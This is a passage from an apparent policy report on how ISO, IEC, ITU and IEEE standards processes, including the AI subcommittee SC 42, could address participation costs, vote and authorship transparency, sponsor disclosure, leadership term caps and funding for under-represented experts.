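The cost of attending is the hardest problem to solve with these rules. ISO and IEC hosts cannot charge participants, and they should offer online access to meetings held in person. In January 2026 South Africa told the ITU's advisory group that only people in the room could take part in its decisions, which excluded members that couldn't pay for travel or get a fellowship. It asked the group to let members take part in decisions online. Most members sympathised, but according to ITU-T they did not accept the proposal, because higher ITU bodies set the policy. The meeting added a sentence to its guidance instead.

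Online access would not have solved the whole problem either, because remote participants still need funding for the work between meetings and miss the conversations in which delegates settle many disputes.

ISO has taken a small step to limit unnecessary projects. From October 2026, a proposal must match its committee's business plan or include an explanation of why it doesn't (ISO, 2026). A proposal that doesn't match can still go ahead, so the rule will probably lead sponsors to write better justifications rather than submit fewer proposals.

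Rules cannot easily limit an editor's control of a draft, because someone has to write it and the other experts may not read closely enough to notice what the editor has changed. The ITU draft would help because it calls for reports of the changes each meeting accepted and rejected. Over time, these reports could show whose wording survived, which a list of editors or a count of proposals cannot show.

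### Publishing votes and authors

The simplest remedy is for ISO to publish each country's votes and comments when a standard comes out, along with the names and employers of the editors who wrote it. Researchers could then test the claims about bloc voting and check officials' claims that their country led a standard.

One objection is that people speak less frankly if their words may become public. The Directives already bar the press from meetings and forbid participants from commenting publicly on what others said there. Engineers from authoritarian countries could face risks at home for criticising a national proposal. Publishing countries' final votes but not individuals' remarks would largely avoid this problem.

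Publishing names could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to expose. Cities that reward authorship would have an official list to base payments on, and companies would have more reason to get their employees' names on it. Publishing comments as well as names would help, because researchers could then see who improved a document and who was only named on its cover. At the ITU, Broadcom proposed recording every meeting and sharing the recordings with registered participants. Other members brought up the cost, and the secretariat has to check the legal implications.

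Of these options, publishing votes and editors' employers would probably bring the most benefit for the effort. The organisations already have the voting records, and editors could name their employers in a minute.

### Disclosing who pays

ISO, the IEC and the ITU could adopt the IEEE's definition of affiliation, which covers indirect sponsors as well as employers. In SC 42, this would have shown that an American chair and an Irish convenor both worked for the Huawei group. It would also show when a consultant had a paying client.

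Some experts would object that their clients are confidential, and national bodies might resent questions about public subsidies. Checking the answers would also take work. The IEEE reduces that work by relying partly on other participants to report false or incomplete disclosures, but this gives rivals a way to harass one another.

The IEEE's disclosure rule is hard to apply to rewards paid after a standard is published. Its wording covers anyone who "will" pay for a person's participation, directly or indirectly. Shenzhen planned to reward a Lenovo subsidiary for its part in an IEEE standard on AI servers, but the money was for the company and depended on the result. It is unclear whether the subsidiary's engineers should have named the city as a sponsor. A better rule would require participants to disclose whether they or their employer expect a payment if the standard is published. This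 would apply equally to a city reward, a consultant's bonus and a grant from an American foundation.

### Capping posts

A cap on leadership posts could limit how many one country or company holds, or how long anyone can stay. A limit of two per country on the 11 convenorships that SC 42 fills itself would remove one Irish convenor and affect neither China nor the United States. A limit of one officer per corporate group would affect Huawei, which employs at least two, but nobody could enforce it without knowing the officers' employers.

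Limiting convenors to nine years, as the Directives limit chairs, would be simpler. WG 3's convenor has served since 2018 and would reach the limit in 2027, when the current term ends. The main objection is that experience is valuable and volunteers are scarce. If an independent expert had to leave and only large companies could afford to provide a replacement, the cap would strengthen the companies whose influence it was meant to limit. It would therefore work best if funding were also available for new candidates.

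SC 42 could also use its existing power to limit the number of experts each country sends to a working group. This would stop a very large delegation from taking up most of the discussion. But it would also remove people willing to draft, and at least one SC 42 project has cancelled meetings because nobody submitted any work. A limit on speaking time or on the number of editors from one company would probably do less damage.

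Another option would be to apply the quarter test to technical specifications on safety. That would make it harder for a sponsor to pass a specification with the help of a few new members. The serious drawback for AI safety is that 11 opponents, rather than 14, would be enough to block a specification in a ballot of 40. This would help anyone who wanted no safety standard at all.

### Paying the people who are missing

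Capping posts and publishing names do not help a consumer group that has never sent anyone. A common fund could pay independent experts and experts from poorer countries for their time as well as their travel. At the illustrative costs used earlier, three years of regular participation would cost RMB 330,000 per expert, so funding one expert from each of 25 developing countries would cost about RMB 8.25 million ($1.2 million). That is less than a third of what Shanghai's market regulator distributed for standards work in November 2025.

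Whoever pays would gain some influence over the experts. Governments might nominate officials, and AI companies might prefer academics who already agree with them. A fund with many contributors and an independent selection panel would reduce this risk, particularly if contributors could not choose the recipients or the projects.

Paid experts might also stop contributing, as many of India's registered experts did. The fund could require evidence of work, such as comments submitted or drafts reviewed. But it should pay the same whether the expert supports or opposes a project.
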